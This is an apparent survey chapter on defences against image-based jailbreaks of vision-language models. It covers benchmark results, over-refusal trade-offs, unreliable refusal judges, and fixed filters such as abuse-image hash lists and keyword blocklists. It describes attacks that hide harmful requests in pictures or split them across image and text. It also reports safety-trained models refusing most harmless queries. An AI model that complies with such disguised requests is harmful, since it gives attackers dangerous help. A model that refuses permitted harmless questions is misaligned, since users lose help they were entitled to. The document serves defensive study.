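Weng and colleagues used six published attacks to turn 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, into test inputs. FigStep, MM-SafetyBench and Hades put the request into the picture, and Hades also adds an optimised perturbation. Visual-Adv, ImgJP and AttackVLM use only perturbations. The six target models were open models from 2023 and early 2024.

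Three of the four defences work on the input. AdaShield puts a warning before the question, CIDER refuses if denoising makes the picture less similar to the question, and JailGuard compares the model's answers to altered copies of the input. The fourth, VLGuard, is a useful comparison because it instead fine-tunes the model on safe and unsafe examples. The table gives average attack success rates, measured with HarmBench's classifier. AdaShield was designed for requests inside pictures and CIDER for perturbations, so each has results only for its own kind of attack.

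| Attack | No defence | AdaShield, fixed prompt | AdaShield, adaptive prompts | CIDER | JailGuard | VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 25.1% | 3.1% | 0.9% | – | 12.0% | 8.5% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 22.2% | 3.5% | 2.0% | – | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Hades | 26.4% | 7.2% | 2.8% | – | 15.5% | 2.9% |
| Visual-Adv, up to 16 of 255 | 36.5% | – | – | 4.3% | 24.1% | 2.6% |
| Visual-Adv, up to 64 of 255 | 36.6% | – | – | 12.0% | 26.5% | 3.6% |
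| Visual-Adv, no limit | 39.8% | – | – | 2.8% | 25.9% | 2.6% |
| ImgJP | 42.1% | – | – | 2.7% | 20.8% | 2.3% |
| AttackVLM | 38.1% | – | – | – | 19.6% | 0.8% |

(The paper prints 16.3% for JailGuard against Hades, but its six separate figures average 15.5%. The VLGuard averages cover only four models.)

Most of AdaShield's protection came from its fixed, handwritten prompt, which alone achieved 81% to 93% of the adaptive prompts' reduction in attack success, depending on the attack. The adaptive prompts mattered more on some models. Against the Hades attack on Qwen-VL, the fixed prompt raised the success rate from 11% to 16%, while the adaptive prompts lowered it to 0.6%.

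JailGuard did worst, which Weng and colleagues attribute to its reliance on the model's own refusals. It detected 26.5% of FigStep inputs on LLaVA-1.5 and 79.5% on Qwen-VL, which had the lowest attack success rates to begin with. The version they tested was also simpler than the original because it only rotated the pictures.

The perturbations in this test were not very strong. On average, a blank image produced harmful answers 39.9% of the time, while the perturbations did so between 36.5% and 42.1% of the time. They made a large difference only on InstructBLIP, where they raised the rate from 10.5% with a blank image to between 27% and 47.5%. Weng and colleagues computed many of the patterns on one model and transferred them to the others, so perturbations computed directly on the target might have been more effective. CIDER's low figures are therefore weak evidence of how it would perform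 against such direct attacks.

### What the defences cost

The next table gives scores on MM-Vet, the set of everyday questions about pictures, where 1 would be perfect.

| Model | No defence | AdaShield, adaptive prompts | CIDER | JailGuard | VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.306 | 0.152 | 0.191 | 0.285 | 0.307 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 0.305 | 0.372 | 0.262 | 0.298 | 0.333 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.492 | 0.495 | 0.292 | 0.246 | 0.504 |
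| InstructBLIP | 0.261 | 0.299 | 0.127 | 0.179 | – |
| MiniGPT-4, 7B | 0.227 | 0.203 | 0.130 | 0.044 | 0.202 |
| MiniGPT-4, 13B | 0.197 | 0.247 | 0.161 | 0.049 | – |

CIDER and JailGuard lowered every score. Both pass an input on unchanged unless they flag it, so nearly all of this loss must come from refusing harmless questions. JailGuard lowered LLaVA-1.5's score only a little but cut the smaller MiniGPT-4's by about four-fifths.

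Weng and colleagues conclude that AdaShield's effect on usefulness ranged from minimal to positive. That fits five of the six models, but the adaptive prompts halved LLaVA-1.5's score on MM-Vet, the usefulness test. They raised the score of LLaVA-1.6, a later version of the same model, by more than a fifth, so testing only one version would have misled a developer about the other. There are no MM-Vet scores for the fixed prompt, so it isn't clear whether the adaptive prompts, which were slightly safer, reduced usefulness more than the fixed one did.

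VLGuard performs best of the four in these two tables. It cut every attack's average success rate to between 0.8% and 8.5% and barely changed the MM-Vet scores. Its one clear failure was on Qwen-VL, where FigStep still succeeded 33% of the time, down from 42%. But MM-Vet would not show whether a model refuses harmless questions that look suspicious.

### Refusing a harmless caption

In November 2024, Guo and colleagues showed safe pictures to models defended by VLGuard's training or by AdaShield's fixed prompt and asked for a description. They report that the models had a strong tendency to refuse. The models also refused many questions from MM-SafetyBench that had been reworded to remove the harmful content.

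The second test is less clear than the first because some of the reworded questions made no sense without their original pictures, and refusing those could be reasonable. Guo and colleagues could not easily separate these cases, so they looked mainly at how much each defence raised the refusal rate.

In *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard and measured how many harmful queries it refused and how many harmless ones it answered. The harmless queries came from MM-SafetyBench and from MOSSBench, whose questions look dangerous but are harmless.

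| Training | MM-SafetyBench: harmful refused | MM-SafetyBench: harmless answered | MOSSBench: harmful refused | MOSSBench: harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 98% | 14% | 97% |
| VLGuard | 100% | 9% | 90% | 21% |
| VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples | 97% | 43% | 76% | 58% |

Weng and colleagues had also added 5,000 ordinary examples to VLGuard, and their LLaVA-1.5 went from 0.306 to 0.307 on MM-Vet. The two groups trained their models separately, so the results need not match exactly. Still, a nearly unchanged MM-Vet score evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will answer a harmless question about drain cleaner.

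### More refusals, or better ones?

A defence can reduce harmful answers by making a model refuse more of everything, or by making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Long and colleagues call the first effect "safety shift" and the second "harmfulness discrimination". To separate them, they asked the model whether it would comply with each query and read off the probability of refusal. With $p(x)$ for this probability without a defence and $p_\delta(x)$ with defence $\delta$, the average shift for a set $S$ of queries is

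$$\text{shift}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in S}\big[p_\delta(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x \in S}\big[p(x)\big]$$

They compute this separately for harmful and harmless queries. A second measure shows whether the two groups moved apart. With $P_h$ and $P_b$ for the distributions of refusal probabilities on harmful and harmless queries, and $\text{Dist}$ for a distance between distributions, it is

$$\Delta = \text{Dist}(P_b^\delta, P_h^\delta) - \text{Dist}(P_b, P_h)$$

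Suppose a model's average probability of refusal is 0.4 for harmful queries and 0.2 for harmless ones. One defence raises both by 0.3, to 0.7 and 0.5, so the gap between them stays at 0.2. Another defence changes them to 0.6 and 0.1. It stops fewer harmful queries than the first, but it widens the gap to 0.5, and the model refuses fewer harmless queries than it did without a defence.

In tests on LLaVA-1.5-13B, safety reminders and safety training mainly made the model more likely to refuse all queries, harmful or not, while captions and other changes to the query helped it distinguish harmful queries from harmless ones. Random noise did neither, as expected, because the attacks contained no optimised perturbation for it to disrupt.

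Long and colleagues then measured the model's actual answers under 28 defences, 13 of them single methods and 15 combinations. The table shows some of the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The written reminder comes from the AdaShield paper.

| Defence | MM-SafetyBench: harmful refused | MM-SafetyBench: harmless answered | MOSSBench: harmful refused | MOSSBench: harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 98% | 14% | 97% |
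| Written reminder | 12% | 96% | 32% | 96% |
| Safety training | 20% | 95% | 50% | 88% |
| Caption added to the image | 9% | 98% | 21% | 98% |
| Caption instead of the image | 16% | 95% | 34% | 94% |
| Part of the image masked | 7% | 97% | 12% | 98% |
| Example refusals and safety training | 60% | 90% | 65% | 77% |
| Caption instead of the image, and written reminder | 96% | 25% | 93% | 16% |

No single defence did well on MM-SafetyBench. The best combination, example refusals with safety training, refused 60% of the harmful queries and answered 90% of the harmless ones. On MOSSBench, where harmless questions are harder to recognise, the share of harmless questions answered with the same combination fell by 20 percentage points.

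The combination in the last row is close to what ECSO does to the inputs it flags. When it was applied to every input, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused three-quarters of MM-SafetyBench's harmless queries. ECSO's judging step therefore reduces refusals of harmless queries as well as saving time. The effect also depends on the model. With the same combination, the 13B version refused 60% of the harmful queries and answered 80% of the harmless ones.

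These answers are weaker evidence of better discrimination than the probabilities are. On MOSSBench, adding a caption made LLaVA-1.5-13B slightly worse at both refusing harmful queries, which fell from 30% to 27%, and answering harmless ones, which fell from 96% to 94%. Long and colleagues worked mostly with LLaVA models and do not claim that the two effects explain defences on every other design.

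Long and colleagues' figure for the written reminder is also hard to reconcile with MMJ-Bench, where AdaShield's fixed prompt reduced the success rate of MM-SafetyBench attacks on LLaVA-1.5 from 27% to 1.5%. Long and colleagues placed the reminder in the system prompt, and the two groups used different requests and scoring. These differences may explain part of the gap, but neither group tested whether they do.

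### What a judge counts as a refusal

Many evaluations decide whether an attack failed by searching the answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry". Guo and colleagues showed that this test can be unreliable by telling three models to answer every question and then add an apology. FigStep's measured success rate fell almost to zero, although the instruction had not told the models to withhold anything.

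The same instruction raised the measured refusal rate on MM-Vet's harmless questions from 0% to nearly 100%. InternVL2, which followed instructions best of the three models, reached 100%, but its accuracy fell only slightly, so it was still answering the questions. The instruction's FigStep score would have made it look like an excellent defence if no one had tested harmless requests or read the answers.

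Guo and colleagues also compared keyword matching with the safety classifier Llama Guard. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. With $p_o$ for the share of answers on which two judges agree, and $p_e$ for the share expected if they labelled the answers independently, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose two judges each classify 90 of 100 answers as safe. If their choices were independent, they would agree on about $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$ of the answers. Agreement of 82% therefore gives a kappa of 0, and 91% gives 0.5.

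For most combinations of models and tests, kappa was close to zero or negative, so one judge's verdict was almost no help in predicting the other's. Kappa doesn't show which judge was right, and it can be low when nearly all answers belong to one class, as often happens with a very strong attack or defence. Despite this poor agreement, *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) still uses keyword matching to count refusals.

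Language models used as judges also disagree with each other. In Weng and colleagues' test, GPT-4 put FigStep's average success rate at 51.7%, about twice the figure from HarmBench's classifier. GPT-4 saw only the answer and had to decide whether it contained unsafe content. Weng and colleagues suspect that models often described the harmful text in the picture without following its instructions, and that GPT-4 counted these descriptions as harmful while the classifier did not.

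Hades scored highest with GPT-4 as the judge (54.1%), but ImgJP scored highest with the classifier (42.1%). The defence results use only the classifier, so GPT-4 might have ranked the defences differently too.

### When a low success rate means poor eyesight

An attack through a picture works only if the model can interpret the picture. FigStep succeeded on 6% of inputs with the smaller MiniGPT-4 and 14% with InstructBLIP, according to HarmBench's classifier. Weng and colleagues read the answers and found that InstructBLIP only repeated the text in the picture, while MiniGPT-4 responded as if asked to draw something and said it could not. Neither model had identified the request as harmful. JailGuard's reduction of FigStep's success rate from 6% to 0% on MiniGPT-4 is therefore little evidence that the defence works.

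*OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 attacks and 15 defences. One attack, MML, disguises a request across the picture and the text. It succeeded 56.6% of the time on GPT-4o but only 0.67% on LLaVA-1.5, a much weaker model from 2023. LLaVA-1.5 probably could not work out the disguised request. If it became better at reading pictures, it could become less safe by this measure without losing any of its safety training.

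Jia and colleagues also replaced the simple verdict of safe or unsafe with three scores. The first, $H$, rates the possible harm from 1 to 10. The second, $A$, rates from 1 to 5 how well the answer does what the user asked, and the third, $D$, rates its detail on the same scale. An attack counts as successful only if

$$H \ge 3, \quad A \ge 3 \quad \text{and} \quad D \ge 3$$

A model that describes a typographic image without following its instructions might score 5, 2 and 3, so the attack counts as a failure. An answer that names a type of fraud in one vague sentence might score 5, 4 and 2, and fails for lack of detail. Under its MMJ-Bench instructions, GPT-4 would probably have judged at least the second answer unsafe. The stricter rule better measures how much practical help an attacker received, but, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge, it also credits a model that was vague only because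 it lacked the information to give more detail.

FigStep's reported success rate on undefended LLaVA-1.5 shows how much these choices matter. VLGuard's developers reported 90.4% for the 7B version, and Guo and colleagues measured 65.6%. Weng and colleagues got 84% or 50.5%, depending on the judge, and Jia and colleagues got 15.5%. The requests differed as well as the judges, so the range can't be attributed to scoring alone. Still, a defence that brought the rate down to 15% would be a large improvement on the VLGuard figure but almost no improvement on Jia and colleagues' figure.

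### The same defences on GPT-4o

Jia and colleagues tested most of their defences on GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024, against four attacks. Besides FigStep and MML, they used CS-DJ, which distracts the model with unusual images, and HIMRD, which divides a harmful request between picture and text. The table gives attack success rates for some of the defences. QGuard classifies the input, and MLLM-Protector checks the answer and rewrites it if harmful.

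| Defence | CS-DJ | FigStep | MML | HIMRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | 9.7% | 56.6% | 12.9% |
| AdaShield, fixed prompt | 9.1% | 1.3% | 37.9% | 1.4% |
| ECSO | 13.2% | 8.3% | 27.5% | 5.7% |
| JailGuard | 3.1% | 9.1% | 56.1% | 10.1% |
| CIDER | 3.2% | 9.2% | 55.5% | 10.1% |
| QGuard | 18.7% | 2.6% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| MLLM-Protector | 14.9% | 4.6% | 0.3% | 3.7% |

JailGuard, the weakest defence in MMJ-Bench, was the most effective against CS-DJ but made almost no difference to the other attacks. CIDER performed similarly, even though it was designed for optimised perturbations. Perhaps both react to unusual images whose meaning changes when they are altered. AdaShield's fixed prompt again did well against FigStep, the kind of attack it was made for, and less well when the request was disguised.

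ECSO halved MML's success rate, possibly because it checks the answer, where a disguised request may have turned into openly harmful text. Checking the answer can't fully explain the result, because ShieldLM also does this but left MML's success rate at 56.3%, while QGuard nearly eliminated the attack by checking only the input.

These results include no comparable figures for harmless requests. QGuard may have recognised the harm in the MML inputs, or it may reject anything that looks odd, and an attack success rate does not show which. The experience with VLGuard is a good reason to withhold judgement until someone has tested QGuard on harmless inputs with the same unusual form.

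Without any added defence, newer models differed widely in how well they resisted attack. The MML attack succeeded 7.5% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4, 15.3% on GPT-5 and 50.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, all released in 2025. The need for an extra defence therefore depended as much on which model was used as on its age.

### Harm that develops over a conversation

All of these tests consist of single questions. The January 2026 benchmark *MTMCS-Bench* uses conversations with three user turns. In the escalating type, the first two questions are innocent and the third reveals a harmful purpose. In the other type, context-switch, the user states the harmful purpose at the start and then asks questions that would be harmless by themselves.

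Each unsafe conversation is paired with a safe one that uses the same picture. For the drain-cleaner photograph, both conversations might begin by asking what the product is and how long it takes to work. The safe one would then end with a question about gloves, and the unsafe one with a question that makes clear the user wants to hurt a flatmate. A model that refused both would score well on caution and badly on helpfulness.

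Liu, Kim and colleagues, who developed the benchmark, added five defences to Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from 2025. GPT-5-mini scored Qwen's caution in the unsafe conversations and its helpfulness in the safe ones, each from 1 to 5. Qwen also had to identify the user's purpose from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table shows results for four of the defences, with the escalating type before the slash and the context-switch type after it. Self-Exam has the model check its own answer.

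| Defence | Caution | Helpfulness | Harmful purpose identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.42 / 2.87 | 3.59 / 3.65 | 49.0% / 76.2% |
| AdaShield, adaptive prompts | 3.49 / 3.89 | 3.49 / 3.64 | 45.9% / 51.3% |
| Defensive Prompt Patch | 3.74 / 4.05 | 3.57 / 3.84 | 51.6% / 54.0% |
| Immune | 2.46 / 3.53 | 3.43 / 2.77 | 50.6% / 82.0% |
| Self-Exam | 3.16 / 3.16 | 3.41 / 3.62 | 49.6% / 75.1% |

*MTMCS-Bench* concludes that defences designed for single questions transfer poorly to conversations, but its figures for the two prompt-based methods are more encouraging. Both raised caution by more than a point and barely changed helpfulness, as would be expected if the model had become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. However, they made the model much worse at identifying a harmful purpose in the context-switch conversations. The model may have become more careful without understanding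 the user any better, or the added text may have interfered with answering a multiple-choice question.

Immune, which uses a safety model to steer the choice of words, did less well. It hardly changed caution in the escalating conversations, and in the context-switch conversations it increased caution but reduced helpfulness considerably. None of the defences improved all three of caution, helpfulness and recognition of the user's purpose in both types of conversation.

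Stronger models had the same difficulty in choosing between caution and helpfulness. In the escalating conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 4.32 for caution and 3.45 for helpfulness, while GPT-5.2 scored 3.40 and 3.82. In the context-switch conversations, GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on both caution (4.50 to 4.00) and helpfulness (4.15 to 2.75). Escalation was harder for most models, presumably because they have to detect when a harmless conversation becomes harmful.

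### Does a defence need to measure the attack?

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested purification, the oldest kind of image defence, on an agent, a model that acts on what it sees. The agent, built on Qwen3-VL-8B, had to pick the right product from five on a shopping page while a perturbation in one product photo pushed it towards the wrong one. These attacks change the agent's choice without asking for anything harmful, so they are not jailbreaks, but they are still a good test of whether purification removes a perturbation.

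When attackers did not know about the defence, a diffusion purifier called DC kept the agent's choice correct on 87.5% of the attacked pages. Compression, colour reduction and added noise kept it correct on at most 40%, at settings that reduced accuracy on clean pages no more than DC did.

DC adapts by adding more noise to the parts of the picture the model attends to most, but removing this feature made no clear difference. Another adaptive purifier, SSNI, estimates how much noise each input needs. It kept 56.7% of choices correct, while a fixed noise level that lowered performance on clean pages by the same amount kept 75.0%. The perturbations were visible but smooth enough that SSNI's estimate hardly changed, so it treated attacked photos much like clean ones.

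Purification also made text in images harder to read. On questions about writing in photographs, DC lowered accuracy by 35.7 percentage points when it first shrank the picture to 256 by 256 pixels, the size its diffusion model expects, but by only 4.0 points when it processed the full-size picture in tiles and took a vote over 20 purified versions. The second method would be more likely to keep the drain-cleaner label readable, but at about 1.4 seconds per version, purification would take roughly 28 seconds per question if the system made the versions one after another.

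### Attackers who know the defence

Lin and colleagues found that input transformations that look strong against attackers who don't know about them can protect much less once attackers account for them. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) found the same.

This agrees with the 2018 results on image classifiers, but the new evidence is limited. The second paper studies manipulated confidence scores, and its informed test of randomised smoothing covers only some of its models. Neither paper measures how often an informed attacker could obtain a harmful answer from a defended chat model.

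*Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) had a more favourable result. It introduced DiffCAP, which adds noise until the meaning of the picture stops changing, and reports that this defence held up against an attacker with full knowledge of it. Lin and colleagues, however, found that DiffCAP gave little protection on the shopping pages, even against attackers unaware of it. Their perturbations there were much larger than those DiffCAP's developers had used, so both findings can be true. Robustness to faint perturbations may therefore not extend to visible ones.

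The common tests do not show how most of the defences they compare would perform against an informed attacker. Weng and colleagues tested AdaShield, CIDER, JailGuard and VLGuard with attacks that existed independently of those defences, and Jia and colleagues did the same in a comparison that added ECSO. Long and colleagues used fixed sets of questions, and the conversations in *MTMCS-Bench* do not change in response to Defensive Prompt Patch, Immune or Self-Exam. AdaShield's 0.9% on FigStep is therefore the success rate of an attack designed without AdaShield in mind.

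## Where fixed filters still suffice in 2026

AdaShield's handwritten warning gave most of the protection of its adaptive prompts, so a defence can be useful without adapting to the input. Whether a fixed filter is enough depends mostly on the task. It works best when someone can list everything forbidden, when a match is a violation whatever the context, and when most users aren't trying to get round the filter. It also suits operators who need fast, repeatable, auditable decisions. Matching images against known child abuse material comes much closer to meeting all these conditions than a word list for image prompts, which usually fails at least the first two.

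### Matching known abuse images

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, keeps a list of hashes of child sexual abuse images and videos. A hash is a short string computed from a file. A service can hash each upload and check it against the list without holding the original images. According to the IWF's *All-time hash data*, the list contained 3,224,085 hashes at the end of 2025. The charity added 317,101 new images and videos that year, and 54 member organisations subscribed.

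An exact, or cryptographic, hash changes completely if the file changes at all, and the IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* points out that altering one pixel is enough. False matches are therefore negligible, but a copy resized or saved in another format no longer matches. A perceptual hash solves this by giving similar strings to pictures that look similar. The IWF supplies its list in both forms.

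*Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, works through a simple perceptual hash. The software converts a picture to greyscale, divides it into 25 squares and gives each square a 1 or a 0, depending on whether it is brighter or darker than the average. To compare two pictures, it counts the positions at which their hashes differ. The first hash in the table is Ofcom's, and the other two are invented. The match threshold is a difference of 3.

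| Picture | Hash | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture on the list | 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011 | 0 | Match |
| Slightly edited copy | 01000 01010 01110 01111 11011 | 1 | Match |
| Unrelated picture | 10110 00101 11010 01000 01101 | 15 | No match |

With $H$ for the hash function, $D$ for the list, $d$ for the difference and $\varepsilon$ for the threshold, the rule for a picture $x$ is

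$$\text{match}(x) \iff d\big(H(x), h\big) \le \varepsilon \text{ for at least one } h \in D$$

A higher threshold catches more heavily edited copies, but also more unrelated pictures.

PDQ is a 256-bit perceptual hash that Meta released as open source in 2019. It shrinks a greyscale version of the image to 64 by 64 pixels, measures 256 coarse patterns of light and dark, and uses one bit to record whether each is stronger than the median. The recommended threshold for a match is 31 differing bits, according to software documentation on pkg.go.dev. Two random 256-bit strings would differ in about 128 places, with a standard deviation of 8, so they would almost never match by chance.

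Pictures are not random strings, however. Ofcom reproduces two unrelated, unaltered pictures that have the same hash under NeuralHash, Apple's perceptual hash function. Even if only one comparison in a trillion gave a false match, a service that checks 100 million uploads a day against the millions of entries on the IWF's list would get about 320 false matches a day.

### Judging the image before the filter runs

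Hash matching can treat every true match as a violation because people have already made the difficult decision about the image. IWF assessors look at every image before adding it to the hash list, and a separate team checks their work. A 16- or 17-year-old may look like an adult, so the assessors use information from the UK government's Child Abuse Image Database to confirm that a victim was under 18.

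Few subjects other than child sexual exploitation allow a simple rule with no exceptions. *FlowGuard* (2026) includes instructions for a model that judges generated images. The instructions list no exceptions for child sexual exploitation, but they allow non-explicit artistic or educational content under nudity and material about prevention or recovery under self-harm.

Even here, the law varies by country. The IWF keeps a separate list of web pages with drawings and computer-generated images of abuse, because these are illegal in the UK but not in many other countries. It also labels the entries on its main list to fit several countries' legal categories.

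A hash-matching decision is easy to repeat, since the same file, hash function and threshold always give the same result. The list is much harder to audit. Ofcom notes that outsiders may be unable to find out why a hash is on a list, because possessing the original image could be illegal. A wrong entry could therefore go unnoticed. An operator that wants to switch to a better hash function would probably have to build a new list from scratch, unless someone has kept the original files.

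Perceptual hashes work well despite ordinary changes to a picture, such as a new file format or a small logo. They are weaker against people who deliberately alter a picture to avoid a match. Researchers have avoided matches with changes that a person would not notice, although in 2022 Ofcom found little evidence on how well such methods would work against real services. Keeping the hash function secret makes these attacks harder, but it also prevents outsiders from finding faults. Hash matching is therefore mainly useful against people who share files without altering them much.

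### Why new images escape

A hash list can match only images that someone has already found. It also compares whole pictures rather than the objects in them. In Ofcom's example, two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may match, while two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not.

This is a serious limit for image generators, since nearly everything they produce is new. CARE's *Online AI-generated child sexual abuse material increased in 2025* (2026) reports that IWF analysts judged 8,029 AI-generated images and videos to show realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. None could have matched a hash list before someone found it and added its hash. Once its hash is listed, an AI-generated image is as easy to match as any other, and the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) offers a list of such images.

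OpenAI's developer guide, *Build with child safety in mind*, recommends hash lists for known material and trained classifiers for previously unseen material. One of these classifiers, Google's Content Safety API, gives each file a priority for human review. A hash match means that a file is very likely a copy of a particular illegal image, whereas a classifier's score is an estimate, which a person should check.

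Hash matching remains useful for checking images that users upload. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation and abuse* reports that some users uploaded abuse images to ChatGPT and asked for detailed descriptions of them. The company says its tools against this include hash matching and a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation. When abuse appears to be ongoing, its staff investigate further and send NCMEC an additional report.

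### Lists of addresses, terms and names

The IWF also lists the addresses of web pages where it has confirmed abuse images. Each address identifies one page, so the charity says it never blocks a legitimate website by mistake. That claim depends on constant upkeep, because a page's content can change. The IWF's *Our Dynamic Lists* describes daily checks of every address and two updates a day. In 2025 the list held an average of 6,923 addresses at any time, and staff added an average of 1,212 a day. At that rate, an address stayed on the list for a little under six days on average, so a copy from the previous month would have been nearly useless.

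Terms are harder to list than addresses. The IWF's keyword list contains slang and codes that offenders use, some of which have an innocent meaning in English but a criminal one in another language. Analysts test new entries every month. The IWF recommends the list for moderating chats, filtering search results and flagging files that need investigation. Flagging is safer for terms with an innocent meaning, because a person can then look at the context.

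Fixed filters work only partly for names of real people. If a service has decided never to depict certain politicians, it can list their names, and most prompts that contain a listed name will break the rule. But the operator has to update the list after each election, and the filter may block someone who wants a birthday card for a friend with the same name as a minister.

Midjourney's 2023 ban on the word "arrest" may have been a reasonable emergency measure, but it was a poor long-term rule because the word was only loosely connected to the misuse. Users could make a fake photograph of an arrest without the word, and including it was not a sign of bad intent. Within about two months, the company had replaced word blocking with an AI moderator.

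A keyword list can still score well in a test. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) built one from the 20 most frequent keywords in each category of risky prompt and reports that it detected risky prompts with 92.9% accuracy. The keywords apparently came from the same collection as the test prompts, an advantage the list would not have with new users. The score also does not show how many harmless prompts the list would block. The earlier Latent Guard tests included both risky and harmless prompts. In those tests, the word list performed best on explicit prompts about held-out concepts but did worse than guessing on synonyms.

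### Cleaning the input

Some fixed rules remove parts of an input without judging the request. Text can contain invisible characters, which people often paste in by accident from a web page. An invisible character in the middle of a word on the filter's list can stop the word from matching. Deleting these characters before the comparison fixes this and gives the same result every time.

A rule that deletes invisible characters still needs exceptions. Persian spelling uses one to keep certain letters apart, and many family emoji are made of several emoji joined by another invisible character. A system can delete these characters from the copy it checks and keep them in the copy it sends to the model. It can delete invisible characters with no ordinary use from both copies.

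Photographs can also contain hidden text in their metadata, such as the time, the location and a caption. LLaVA's image encoder receives only pixels, so the caption would not reach the model, but a larger system that also reads the file's text fields could pass it on. Removing the metadata prevents this and keeps the user's location private.

Stripping metadata can also delete useful information. OpenAI attaches C2PA metadata, a standard record of where a picture came from, to the output of ChatGPT Images 2.5. Another service that strips all metadata on arrival will lose this record, so it makes sense to read the record before stripping the file. OpenAI also embeds SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind, in the picture itself rather than its metadata.

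Neither kind of cleaning changes an image's pixels, so the drain-cleaner label remains readable. A harmful request in a typographic image also remains readable, so cleaning can't replace other checks, although it makes them more reliable.

### The layers OpenAI discloses

Current image generators combine fixed lists with checks based on meaning. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI*, from October 2025, lists "hash-matching" and "blocklists" among the company's guardrails, alongside reasoning models and other automated systems. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*, from September 2025, describes safety models that examine a video generator's prompts, frames from the finished videos, transcripts of their sound, and users' comments.

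OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a system that can search the web and make several pictures from one prompt, with safeguards built on those of the previous version. The safeguards for Images 2.5, released in September 2026, have the same basis. Models check each request before generation and each picture afterwards. One examines the prompt together with any uploaded pictures, which helps it recognise a harmful edit that neither would reveal alone. For biological risks, other models and human reviewers also look for patterns of misuse afterwards, and OpenAI may suspend the user's account.

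The Images 2.5 card attributes all these decisions to models and mentions no word list. This suggests that word lists no longer do much of the filtering, though OpenAI may still use one, since a system card need not describe every component.

OpenAI tested the system with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. The table gives some of the results for the more detailed of its two models.

| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
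|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Political content | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Violent and non-violent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

The system blocked most of the sexual prompts but answered nine in ten political prompts with a picture that broke no rule. A list of political terms would have blocked many of those prompts. The card does not explain how the system produced the safe pictures, and it gives no figures for harmless prompts, so we can't tell how often the system refuses them. The share of unsafe pictures was 1.64% for Images 2.0, and OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the two versions on this measure.

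### Most blocked prompts can be harmless

Harmful prompts are presumably a small minority on most services. Suppose 1% of 100,000 prompts are harmful, and a filter catches 90% of the harmful prompts and wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless ones. It stops 900 of the 1,000 harmful prompts but also blocks 1,980 of the 99,000 harmless ones, so more than two-thirds of the prompts it blocks are harmless.

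With $\pi$ for the share of prompts that are harmful, $r$ for the share of harmful prompts caught and $f$ for the share of harmless prompts blocked, the share of blocks that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.02} \approx 31\%$$

If only one prompt in a thousand were harmful, the same filter would stop 90 harmful prompts and block 1,998 harmless ones, so about 4% of its blocks would be correct. Word lists have this problem, but exact hashes largely avoid it because their $f$ is practically zero.

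### Cascades

One remedy is a cascade, in which a cheap check decides which inputs get a costly one. If the cheap check takes $t_1$ seconds, the costly one takes $t_2$, and the cheap check sends on a share $s$ of $N$ prompts, the total time is

$$T = N\,(t_1 + s\,t_2)$$

Liu, Khakzar and colleagues measured 0.383 seconds per prompt for a language model, so a million prompts would take about 106 hours of computation. If a faster check forwards only 5% of them, the language model needs about 5.3 hours. Using Latent Guard as that first check would add about 17 minutes.

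Prompts that pass the first check skip the second, so the saving is safe only if the first check misses few harmful prompts. The next table continues the example with 100,000 prompts, assuming that the second check catches 95% of harmful prompts and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. The strict filter is the one from the example, and the broad filter flags 98% of harmful prompts and 20% of harmless ones.

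| Arrangement | Prompts given the costly check | Time for costly check | Harmful prompts stopped | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict filter alone | 0 | none | 900 | 1,980 |
| Costly check alone | 100,000 | 10.6 hours | 950 | 990 |
| Strict filter, then costly check | 2,880 | 18 minutes | 855 | 20 |
| Broad filter, then costly check | 20,780 | 2.2 hours | 931 | 198 |

Used alone, the broad filter would refuse a fifth of all harmless prompts, which would be intolerable. As a first stage it works better than the strict filter, because the second check can correct a false alarm but not a miss. The numbers hold only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If one check wrongly flags a harmless prompt, the other may well do the same, so the last column is probably too optimistic.

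A word list is a poor way to choose which prompts get the compute-intensive check, because a reworded prompt would skip it. An operator can instead let the list block its matches immediately and send everything else to that check. The list's misses then matter much less, but its false alarms become final. This saves little computation unless many prompts match, though it does avoid generating the blocked pictures. It suits hash lists and confirmed web addresses better than ordinary words.

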